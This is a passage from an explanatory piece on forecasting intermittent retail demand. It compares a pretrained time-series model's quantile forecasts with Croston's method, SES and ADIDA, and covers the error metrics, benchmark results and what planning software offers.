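TimesFM-3's usual forecast scored well on MASE because the forecast was close to zero. Ebrahim and colleagues also accumulated its errors over time, as a stock position would, and found that ordering by this forecast would cause persistent stock-outs, almost as bad as those from the zero forecast. Averaging the model's nine quantiles to forecast the mean removed nearly all of the bias. This mean forecast did about as well as the corrected Croston method and the plain average of the history.

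The pretrained model was no better at describing uncertainty either. Its quantiles had an average pinball loss of 0.288 to 0.325, while the quantiles of the past observations had 0.282 to 0.314 and were slightly better at every length. Four other pretrained models gave similar results. However, the comparison favours the past observations because simulated sales were independent from one period to the next, so there was no pattern for a model to find. Real customers who restock at intervals might create such a pattern. The researchers had no real intermittent series to check this, since M4 contains none.

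### What planning software offers

The textbook chapter calls Croston's method an industry standard for intermittent demand. It says this is partly because the method is simple and partly because trends and seasons are hard to detect among so many zeros, where a more complex model easily fits noise. It also reports that no other method has consistently beaten the corrected version. Free packages for R and Python include Croston's method, and Infor offers it in its commercial software for items such as spare parts. Its availability in software doesn't show how many firms use it, or how many still apply SES to every item.

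A firm can also keep SES but apply it to sales totalled over longer periods or several shops, which removes many of the zeros. One method, ADIDA, makes each period as long as the average interval between sales, applies SES to the totals, and spreads the forecast back over the shorter periods. In M5 it scored 0.955, compared with 0.969 for SES.

Makridakis and colleagues expected retailers to adopt methods like the M5 winner's more slowly than researchers would. The software would have to be similarly accurate without special tuning, need little enough computation to make up to millions of forecasts a week, and connect to the firm's other systems. If it could not do all this, they expected firms to use the best of the simple benchmarks instead.
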